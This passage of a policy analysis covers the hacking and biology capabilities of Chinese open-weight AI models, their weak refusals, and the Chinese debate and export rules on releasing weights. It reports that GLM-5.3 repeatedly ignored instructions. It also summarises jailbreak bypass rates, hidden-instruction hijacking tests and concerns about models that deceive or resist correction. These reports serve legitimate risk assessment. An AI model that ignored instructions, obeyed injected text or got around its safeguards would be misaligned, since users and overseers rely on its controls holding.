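
Outside testers confirmed the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly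 available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

In another comparison, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). By the end of August, people could therefore download a model with an ability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release in April.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI tested it against Mythos 5 on three new networks with better protection than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

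- The first network had antivirus software on every machine, and AISI had turned off the weaker ways of logging in. The model started inside it and had to complete 23 steps. Kimi finished in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2.
- In the second, the model started outside with no passwords and could reach only one vulnerable website. Kimi finished once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 got no further than step 21 of 23.
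- The third had no known weakness. Neither model broke in during 12 attempts, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

Ten attempts are too few to rank Kimi above Mythos 5. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. The networks also had no active defenders, and AISI did not test other skills, such as building attacks on new software flaws. But the result shows that an open-weight model can now get past some ordinary defences.

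A successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, each takeover of the first network would cost about $140 with the failures included. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that open-weight models are still about as far behind closed models as before, but that the abilities becoming openly available have grown. AISI thinks open-weight models will probably gain the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

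### How often do the models refuse?

CAISI sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used well-known tricks for getting around refusals. The testers then asked it to build attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks that mentioned no malicious purpose, and it never refused.

The difference matters because defenders also build attacks, to check whether a flaw is serious. Refusing all such work would make a model of little use to them, but a model that refuses only when someone admits to bad intentions will help any criminal who doesn't mention them.

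This may also explain why GLM-5.2 looked less cautious in another test. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

Tests found weak safeguards in other Chinese models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only occasionally. Anthropic's researchers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in this result, but the government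 tests of other Chinese models found similar weaknesses. AISI encountered no refusals when it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro through an API, without altering the model.

Refusal scores are less informative for open-weight models because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The refusal score mainly shows how much help a casual user would get, so the capability score is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

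In their capability tests, CAISI and AISI used versions of the closed American models with some safeguards switched off, to find out the most the models could do. The public can't normally get those versions, so someone looking for help with an attack might get more from GLM-5.3 than from a stronger closed model that blocks the request.

### Biology

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the "dual-use" tasks, which could help with either medicine or weapons. In CAISI's test, it answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, but many more than the American ones.

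CAISI graded how fully the models answered but did not check whether the answers were correct. SaferAI's result covers both willingness to help and skill on test questions. Neither result shows that a beginner could make a biological weapon with GLM-5.2. Making one would also take materials, equipment and practical skill.

Poor biology safeguards are also common elsewhere. In 2025, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI began monitoring about 50 models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 percent of the models refused more than four-fifths of the time, and 35 percent refused less than a fifth of the time.

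### Openness or nationality?

In Concordia AI's results, a model's risk seems to depend more on its developer than on its country. Concordia combined ability and safety scores into a risk index for hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had stable, low risk in all four areas. The risk scores of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax for hacking, biology and chemistry rose and then fell. Grok, an American model, had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk, and Tencent's Hunyuan had a steep rise in biological risk.

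In Concordia AI's first report, open and closed models were about equally safe overall, but the open ones scored notably lower in biology. The report covers models from 2025, before the large jump in hacking ability. It also compares models as released, so it doesn't measure how much less safe an open model could become after someone altered it.

Western closed models have weak safeguards too. According to The Next Web, the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that reliably bypassed the refusals of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the owner of a closed model can fix such weaknesses for every user at once, which no developer, Chinese or American, can do for an open model.

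Chinese open models are currently riskier than American ones partly because they are better. In December, the best American open-weight model was nearly twice as far behind the closed leaders on Raschka's index as Kimi K3.1 Pro was. Some American developers have also tested their open models more thoroughly before release. In 2025, OpenAI trained a copy of its open model gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and published the results. Unlike a refusal test, this kind of test measures how dangerous a malicious user could make the model.

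Some test results are more favorable to the Chinese models. CAISI tested whether instructions hidden in emails and documents could hijack GLM-5.2 while it was working for a user. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded, but new attacks designed by CAISI succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against American closed models.

### How much danger does a release add?

The marginal risk of a release is the danger it adds to that already posed by other tools. A model that is good at hacking may add little risk if attackers already have something nearly as good.

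Suppose criminals already have a foothold in 1,000 small companies whose networks resemble the first of AISI's three new ones. With Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate of 30 percent, they would take over 300. Suppose also that they could have taken over 10 percent with the tools they had before. The release then adds

1,000 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 200 takeovers.

The 10 percent figure is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the criminals could already get unrestricted access to a model as good as Mythos 5, which succeeded 20 percent of the time, the release would add only 100.

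Defenders can also use the model. If they used it to secure half of the companies, the criminals would take over 150 of the remaining 500, so the release would add 50 takeovers instead of 200. If defenders secured two-thirds, the release would add none.

People who disagree about open weights often disagree about this last step. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The number of attacks is also fixed in the example, but a cheap model that needs little skill to use would probably attract more criminals and so raise the marginal risk.

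### Which Chinese companies test before release?

Z.ai and Moonshot both published hacking tests for their latest models before releasing the weights. This was a change for Z.ai, which had reported no results on hacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. The Next Web reports that Z.ai also published no safety framework for that model.

Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security companies including Qi An Xin. They used the model to find 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, and rated over 1,000 of them medium or high risk. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations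 to register before using the models that are best at hacking.

The exercise gave software makers a chance to fix those flaws. It seems to have done less to strengthen the model's safeguards, since Anthropic's researchers easily bypassed them a month later.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of hacking. It removed hacking material from the training data and from the exercises the model practised on, while keeping general programming skills. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026)). The failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

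This approach suits open weights better than refusals do, because a user can't simply unlock a skill the model never learned, although someone with enough data and computing power could still teach the model that skill. Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. It wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model can meet that standard and still be the most dangerous one that anyone can download, and AISI's results suggest that this was roughly true of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

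DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. It rated R1 without filters as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated R1 as safer with the filters on DeepSeek's own service, but downloaded copies don't include those filters.

Chinese regulation gives companies little reason to publish such tests. According to The Next Web, Webster thinks the rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology.

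### Known misuse

By 6 October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco's source for this is Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps count model downloads for the ATOM Report. Lambert thinks the lack of attributed attacks weakens the case for banning open models.

It is some evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but it covers only a month, and attackers may spend longer than that inside a network before anyone notices. Investigators may also never learn which model an attacker used, because the developer has no logs from a privately run copy.

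Defensive uses are easier to find because people have a reason to announce them. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach in 2026.

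## How do Chinese experts weigh the spread of dangerous abilities against the benefits?

Chinese experts generally accept that criminals can misuse open-weight models. They disagree about how much danger a release adds and whether the government should ever stop one. Some think openness makes AI safer or adds little risk. Others expect trouble in the United States first, which would give China time to react. Several legal scholars want rules that tighten as models become more capable, and at least one wants to ban the release of certain models.

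### The official wording

The main official text on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The standards committee TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released it on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the first authoritative discussion of the risks of open weights.

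The drafters warn that a defect in an open base model can spread to every model built on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The only specific remedy they propose is better assessment of how flaws spread from open models, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Such assessment would help a company that builds on Qwen, but it would not stop a criminal from retraining Qwen to do harm.

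Some of the framework's general remedies suit open weights better than others. The drafters want developers to keep sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training data, a protection that remains after someone downloads the model. They also want "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, but these must be used by whoever controls the computers running the model.

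The framework also grades risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A developer can test a model's intelligence before releasing it, but can only guess how people will use the weights afterwards.

None of this binds companies, but it could become the basis for rules. Four months after releasing the first version in 2024, TC260 had turned it into a draft list of standards, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risk. Alibaba and Huawei are among the companies thanked in the framework, so businesses that benefit from open models contributed to it. Sheehan and Singer expect control of political content to remain the Party's priority among the nearly thirty risks it covers.

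### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs now at Tsinghua University, defended open models on a panel in Paris on 10 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, was also on the panel. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu thanked him for the "very, very long" document and said she had not finished the Chinese translation, which ran to about 400 pages.

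Fu Ying argued that open source gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems". If anyone can examine a model, more people will look for its flaws, and developers will learn about them sooner. With a closed model, the public has to trust the company. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published its own account of her remarks, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), in which she accepted that open source has risks but found the complete opacity of some large companies' models more worrying. She presented this as the view of Chinese academics and companies, and added that open source fits the Chinese belief in developing AI for the people's benefit.

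Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models. He conceded that, "from a safety point of view", it was easier to find problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT. Fu and Bengio were partly talking about different dangers. Fu was concerned with flaws that neither the developer nor the user wants, and Bengio with users who want to do harm.

Outsiders can find problems in open models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in 2025. It rated nine medium risk and two high risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI. CAICT could have run many of these tests through an API, but researchers need the weights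 to study a model's internal workings or find out how dangerous it becomes after retraining.

Problems in open-weight models are harder to fix than to find. When programmers repair a flaw in Linux, most users want the repair because it protects their own computers. But someone who uses a model to attack hospitals has no reason to replace it with a safer version. Z.ai, for example, can give its next model stronger safeguards than the weak ones in GLM-5.3, but it can't add them to the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

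Fu's argument therefore applies better to accidents than to crime. A bank that runs a model wants to know about its mistakes and will install a better version. Openness helps against criminals mainly if defenders use the same models to fix their own systems before anyone attacks them.

### The case that releases add little risk

Fu Hongyu, Jia Kai and Peng Jingzhi (2026) defend open models more directly in *人工智能开源的价值、风险与生态治理研究*, published in February in the Chinese academic journal *E-Government*. They argue that open-source AI has not produced any "incremental risk" (增量风险), which is close to what other researchers call marginal risk. They see its value in letting many people use the technology. They want regulators to stop treating open-source AI as a separate, fixed category and to focus on whatever danger it adds. Fu and Peng work at Alibaba's research institute, and Alibaba has an obvious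 interest in this conclusion.

The Z.ai engineer whom Cheung and Wang interviewed gave a more practical version of this argument. The engineer said that few people have the computing power to run the largest models on a threatening scale, and that the United States has it but already has stronger models.

Webster adds that attackers need more than a model. Anthropic also had skilled security researchers and a large amount of computing power when it discovered what Mythos could do, and an attacker would need similar resources to get similar results. Webster also thinks that China was already very vulnerable to American spying and sabotage, so AI mostly changes the form of an existing threat.

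Qi Haotian, an international relations scholar at Peking University, contributed to *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (March 2026), a CISS report on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. He argues that AI tools for biological design become highly dangerous only when laboratories have weak oversight, people can get materials across borders, and practical knowledge spreads online. He would therefore rather strengthen institutions and technical safeguards than broadly restrict the spread of AI abilities.

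The hardware argument is the easiest of these to test. The files for Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, or 1,560 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes

1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5,

or at least 20 chips. Few criminals would buy that much hardware. But they can rent chips by the hour, or pay an inference provider for access to the model. In the British tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successful attack on a simulated company network cost about $42. An inference provider can log what its customers do and close their accounts, so renting is riskier for a criminal than owning the hardware, but it is much cheaper.

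The hardware barrier also falls over time, as chips become cheaper and engineers find ways to compress models or train smaller ones to do the same work. Suppose that running a model with a certain ability takes $1 million worth of equipment today and that the cost halves every year. After three years the equipment would cost

$1,000,000 ÷ 2³ = $125,000.

The halving rate is invented, but any steady fall causes the same problem. A company can't withdraw its weights once more people can afford the hardware, so a release that looks safe because few people can run the model may become less safe every year. Security may also improve, reducing the danger, but hospitals and small companies are often slow to replace old systems.

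Another weakness of judging each release by the risk it adds is that small additions accumulate. Between June and August 2026, the best score of an open-weight model on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on Chrome's code, rose from 21.4 percent to 32.2 percent and then to 54.4 percent. The testers used different set-ups, so the exact increases are uncertain. But a regulator who compared each model only with the last open one might have approved every release without considering the total increase of 33 points.

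The answer also depends on which models the regulator uses for comparison. GLM-5.3 added no new ability when compared with Claude Mythos Preview, but most criminals couldn't use that model.

Reassuring evidence can also go out of date quickly. In late 2025, researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published PACEbench, a set of realistic hacking tests. None of the seven models tested could get past real defences such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat. About a year later, Kimi K3.1 Pro took over a simulated network with antivirus software on every machine. The tests were different, but anyone who had used PACEbench to justify releasing a model in 2025 would have needed to check again before the next release.

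Some of China's best-known computer scientists were already more worried. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), met Bengio and other scientists in London. The participants signed a statement warning that groups with limited technical skill could gain some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The warning was about AI in general, but in the CISS report, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University lists both open models and commercial APIs as easy ways for such groups to get these abilities.

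### Learning from American accidents

Several Chinese experts have told Webster that China benefits from being slightly behind. They start from a common Silicon Valley estimate that the best Chinese open models trail the best American ones by about six months. If more capable AI turns out to be dangerous in some unexpected way, Americans will probably find out first. Chinese officials can then block the next open release, or allow it once the developer has fixed the problem. Webster suggests that watching how Americans handle an accident could even make officials more confident about allowing open releases.

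This works only if the danger becomes visible early enough. The condition is

time until the danger shows + time officials need to act < China's lag.

For example, suppose a Chinese company releases the weights of a model four months after a comparable American model comes out. If the danger takes three months to appear in the American model and officials need another two to investigate and act, the Chinese weights will have been public for a month by then. Officials can stop later releases, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

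The lag is also often shorter than six months. On Raschka's index, it was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. For the abilities that made Mythos worrying, it was about four months, the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, which had a similar score for building attacks. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites estimates that a Chinese laboratory might be as little as four months from a product like Mythos.

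China also got a warning from Mythos without an accident happening, but Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by only two weeks for testing before publishing it. Officials and companies may not use the time they have to react.

Misuse poses another problem for the follower argument. Filters and account bans may keep criminals from doing much visible damage with a closed American model, but criminals could do much more with an open Chinese model that has the same abilities. Chinese officials would therefore learn little about the risk of publishing the weights from an absence of American incidents.

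The argument is stronger for loss of control. If an American model began to deceive its users or resist correction, a Chinese model trained in a similar way might do the same, whether its weights were open or closed. Chinese developers could check for that behaviour before release. But this would require American laboratories to share their findings, and they might not publish enough detail for Chinese engineers to reproduce the test.

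China would also lose this protection if it caught up, because it would have no leader ahead of it to watch. At the annual meetings of China's legislature and its main political advisory body in March 2025, Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 praised DeepSeek's open-source strategy for helping China move from follower to global leader in AI, according to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*. Even a follower can be the first to encounter a danger in an area where its own models are stronger, or where far more people use them without supervision.

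### Rules in tiers

The proposal with the most support among Chinese legal scholars is tiered governance, which would set light rules for ordinary models and strict limits for the most sensitive ones. Cheung and Wang name three prominent supporters: Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, and Zhang Huibin of Southwest University of Political Science and Law.

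These scholars don't oppose open release. In *从代码开源到权重开放*, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei (2026) argue that open weights help China get round limits on computing power and adapt models to Chinese chips. They want to turn the weights into widely shared infrastructure by combining legal rules, computing facilities and management of developer communities. Zhang sees tiers as a way to keep most of these benefits while dealing with the riskiest models.

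Chen Bing of Nankai University set out the clearest version in May 2026 at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. The table shows his three tiers as Cheung and Wang describe them.

| Open-source technology | What Chen proposes |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | The developer files with the regulator. |
| Strategic and frontier | The developer must pass a security assessment, and export controls apply. |
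| Core technology bearing on national security | In principle, the developer keeps it closed, or opens it only within a strictly controlled group. |

The plan would usefully concentrate scrutiny on a few releases. A university that publishes a model for translating Uyghur or Tibetan would only have to file it, while Moonshot would face an assessment before publishing its next flagship model.

But Chen's categories describe how important a technology is to China, not how dangerous it is. A small model trained on virus data might have little strategic value but could help someone make a weapon, while a more efficient training method might be strategically valuable and almost harmless. Export controls have two possible aims, protecting China's technological lead and keeping dangerous tools away from criminals. An official who cared mainly about the lead could classify the virus model as ordinary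 and the training method as core.

Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, would sort models by what they can do. In the centre's March 2026 report, she rejects a simple choice between open and closed models. She accepts the usual objections to open models and adds that the technology often spreads faster than governments can write rules. But she also argues that closed models concentrate power in a few companies and don't eliminate misuse. She thinks the danger comes from the fast, uncontrolled spread of certain abilities, not from openness itself.

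Xiao therefore wants companies to decide which abilities they can safely release. She thinks general reasoning and programming help could be open, but that companies should restrict the release of models shown to be capable of advanced deception or to have abilities related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Before publishing any weights, companies should test what a non-expert could do with the model and bring in outside specialists in biology or cybersecurity. They could also start with a small group of researchers, widen access in stages, and delay releasing the weights until safety research has caught up.

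The hacking tests of 2026 show how hard it is to draw this line. Xiao gives programming help as an example of an ability that companies could release, but the skills a model needs to write and repair software also help it find and attack flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than its predecessor even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training. A regulator would have to measure hacking ability separately, and might find that some of the best programming models belong in the restricted group.

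Xiao returned to the subject in August 2026, when she hosted a podcast discussion of Kimi K3 with the Tsinghua legal scholar Chen Tianhao and Li Xiaojian, the founder of an AI company called Fangcun Leap. The topics in CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) include whether open models can be global public goods, what 60 system cards (the safety documents that companies publish with their models) show about testing, and why outside evaluation matters. It also calls the move towards closed benchmarks worrying. Public tests let others check a company's results, but companies can train their models to do well on questions they have already seen, so an evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release may need some questions that the developer doesn't know.

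Much of the discussion concerned the safety of running AI agents, including a governance framework with four layers of threats and seven "pillars". Such controls can stop an agent in a company's network from deleting files or following hidden instructions. But the operator has to choose to install them, so they offer little protection when the operator is the attacker.

Other contributors to the CISS report put more of the burden on governments and developers. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the centre, wants governments to ensure that open-source companies keep supervising the models they release. He also wants countries to coordinate their rules for open models through international bodies. Lu proposes a convention modelled partly on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The convention would set minimum standards for safety reviews of open models, with regular assessments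 and money to help countries comply.

A common minimum would make it harder for a developer to avoid tests by moving to a country with weaker rules. Continuing supervision after release is less practical, because a developer can't monitor copies on other people's computers. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, explains that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons are hard to copy for AI. They depend partly on controlling materials that are difficult to get, while AI models, data and computing power are already widely available to civilians.

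### The Model AI Law

Zhou Hui has gone furthest in turning the idea of tiers into legal text. He led the group that drafted the Model AI Law, a proposal for a single Chinese law on AI. It includes relief for open-source developers, which makes sense because a volunteer who gives away a model earns nothing from it and may not be able to afford the lawyers and testers that a large company can.

This kind of relief suits small, ordinary models. Extending it to the most capable ones would reduce the duties of developers who cannot correct a mistake after release. A developer's size also doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous its model is, because a small team can fine-tune a large company's model and publish something more harmful than the original. A law that combines relief with tiers would need to specify which tier each derivative belongs to and who has to test it.

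The Model AI Law is less official than its name may suggest. It came out of a research project at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and neither the legislature nor the State Council asked for it. Its full title describes it as an "expert draft for suggestions", and a second group of scholars wrote a competing draft. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but AI Safety in China reports that the legislature's more recent plans are vaguer and concludes that the legislature does not treat such a law as urgent.

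In an essay published in late 2025, Zhou argued that China should not develop AI first and regulate it later. He cited scientists who warn that AI more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. He wanted the State Council to have a legal "safety valve" allowing it to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems in extreme cases, under strict conditions to prevent officials from abusing the power.

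This power would work well on a closed model, because the government could order the company to shut down its servers. With an open-weight model, it would work fully only before the company uploaded the files. Afterwards, officials could order Chinese hosts to stop offering the model, but copies in other countries would keep running. Zhou's proposal therefore depends on some assessment before release, so that officials know when they might need to use the power. He acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

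### Weights that should stay private

In a 2026 paper supported by a major national research grant, Huang Li calls for a negative list of things a company may not do, instead of case-by-case decisions about the most dangerous models. According to Cheung and Wang, the list would bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons. It would also cover models whose weights could help someone find weaknesses in computer systems.

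Huang would give up a useful open model if releasing it could lead to many deaths, because a release cannot be undone.

Chinese scholars give several reasons to take the biological risk seriously. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warns that fine-tuned models without safeguards could make it easier for terrorists to get and reconstruct dangerous biological material, according to AI Safety in China. In the CISS report, Xiao Qian cites a study by the American research organisation RAND in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate technical guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. One of them was Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, so people may still have copies of it regardless of how later models behave.

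That study supports the idea that models can reduce the knowledge someone needs. Xiao Qian adds that reports of biological misuse mostly describe possible routes to harm, with little evidence that terrorists have followed them. A negative list would need a test that separates textbook knowledge from real help with a weapon. Counting how often a model refuses biology questions would not distinguish the two.

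The hacking part of Huang's list is harder to apply. Taken literally, a ban on weights that can help people find weaknesses in computer systems would cover many programming models, including GLM-5.3, which Z.ai and its partners used to find flaws for software makers to fix. A workable list would need a threshold, such as the ability to complete a long attack on a defended network without human help. Officials would have to update that threshold as defences improved and other models gained the same ability.

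Developers would also have to test altered copies of a model, not only the version they plan to publish. OpenAI did this with a copy of gpt-oss-120b that it had deliberately made dangerous. A similar test could show whether a criminal with a modest budget could restore an ability that the developer had removed. It would cost more than an ordinary safety test, and the altered copy would be dangerous if it leaked.

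Chinese hospitals and government offices could still use a model that was banned from public release. Chen's top tier would allow limited release within a strictly controlled group, which could let selected organisations benefit from running the model themselves. But weights are easy to copy, and each organisation that receives them could leak them or have them stolen, so sharing a restricted model more widely within China would make it harder to keep from spreading abroad.

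### How representative are these views?

Most people who have written in detail about these proposals are lawyers or policy scholars. Cheung and Wang describe tiered governance as a discussion among legal scholars and in Party media, though they think it is gaining support. In late July 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the idea to a general audience. The coverage suggests that people in state media find the idea acceptable, but it doesn't commit the government to Chen's three tiers. Chen also had an official audience at the Supreme People's Court roundtable, but that is far from official approval.

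The Tsinghua scholars are fairly close to the government, since CISS does research for the foreign and science ministries. They also talk regularly to foreigners. The March 2026 report followed meetings in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. Two of its essays first appeared on Brookings' website. Scholars who take part in such meetings may be more interested in catastrophic misuse than most Chinese officials, or may emphasise it because their foreign partners do.

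CAICT, which is closer to a ministry that regulates the industry, has different priorities. Its 58-page safety report from November 2025 ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It gives loss of control over highly advanced AI medium to low priority because this is unlikely in the near future, though it recommends long-term monitoring. The report does not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, even though CAICT's president has spoken elsewhere about its importance.

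The evidence for the more relaxed positions is thinner. The claim that few people can run the largest models comes from one unnamed engineer at a company that publishes them. Webster heard the follower argument from several Chinese experts he doesn't name, and he presents his explanation of official thinking as a hypothesis. None of these people speaks for the security services or the army, whose opinions may matter more if a dangerous model appears.

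There seems to be no published survey of Chinese AI experts on open weights. The closest evidence is an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, report that 80 percent agreed AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 percent thought the harms could outweigh the benefits. About 85 percent also wanted the government to regulate AI. The students answered questions about AI in general, nine months before DeepSeek-R1 made open models a national success, so their answers don't show which models they would allow a company to release.

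## What has the Chinese government begun to restrict?

The Chinese government still lets companies publish their models' weights, but it now wants advance notice of some releases. Since 16 October 2026, companies have had to register exports of certain AI technologies with the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). The ministry has also proposed requiring export licences for the largest and most capable models. A company that publishes the weights of such a model would get its licence almost automatically.

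### The talks of summer 2026

On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the talks covered open and closed models, including some unreleased ones. Officials also suggested restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Another proposal was to treat the theft or leak of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law of 2015, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026).

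The talks had been going on since June, and China's state planning agency also took part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. At that stage the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Later in July, the Financial Times reported that MOFCOM was consulting chip companies too, as summarised in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

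Chinese laboratories don't seem to have felt much pressure. Their leaders said at the Shanghai conference in July that the government had not pushed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The report warns, however, that support for open weights may be less durable than the laboratories believe. The two accounts are compatible, because officials can ask companies about future rules without asking them to change anything yet.

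The companies also had a say in the draft. Yuyuan Tantian, the commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, described the drafting in a post of 22 October, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). According to the post, officials began work in the first half of the year and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Two lawyers who took part, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, said that officials kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry progressed, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. State media have a reason to describe the process this way, but the draft's exemptions do cover most of what an exporter would ask for.

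### Announcement No. 48

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48 on 16 October. It contains a draft that has no legal force yet and a registration duty that took effect the same day.

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances, while exports of restricted technologies go through a review, as CSET explains in its translation of the 2025 catalogue. The ministries want to prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November.

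The registration duty applies until the final catalogue takes effect. A company must register before exporting any technology on the draft list, and exports that were already under way count too. The duty covers three kinds of transaction:

- selling ownership of the technology to someone abroad
- licensing technology held in China for use abroad
- a change of ownership or control that puts the technology in foreign hands

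MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. Companies have to name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the value of the deal. The ministry's spokesperson said that companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and that the aim of the reporting was to learn how much demand there was for such exports and to guard against possible risks. Companies have to tell the ministry about a planned export, but they apparently don't have to wait for permission, since the announcement describes no approval step.

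The ministries do not seem to have published a final catalogue as of early December 2026. For the previous large revision, MOFCOM issued a draft on 30 December 2022 and took comments until 28 January 2023. The final version came out on 21 December 2023, almost eleven months after comments closed. At the same pace, the new catalogue would arrive in October 2027. The ministries may move faster this time, since they consulted the main companies before publishing the draft.

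In the earlier revision, the ministry also proposed to loosen restrictions. Its 2022 proposal would delete 32 technologies from the list and add only 7, to create better conditions for international cooperation.

### Size, data and malicious code

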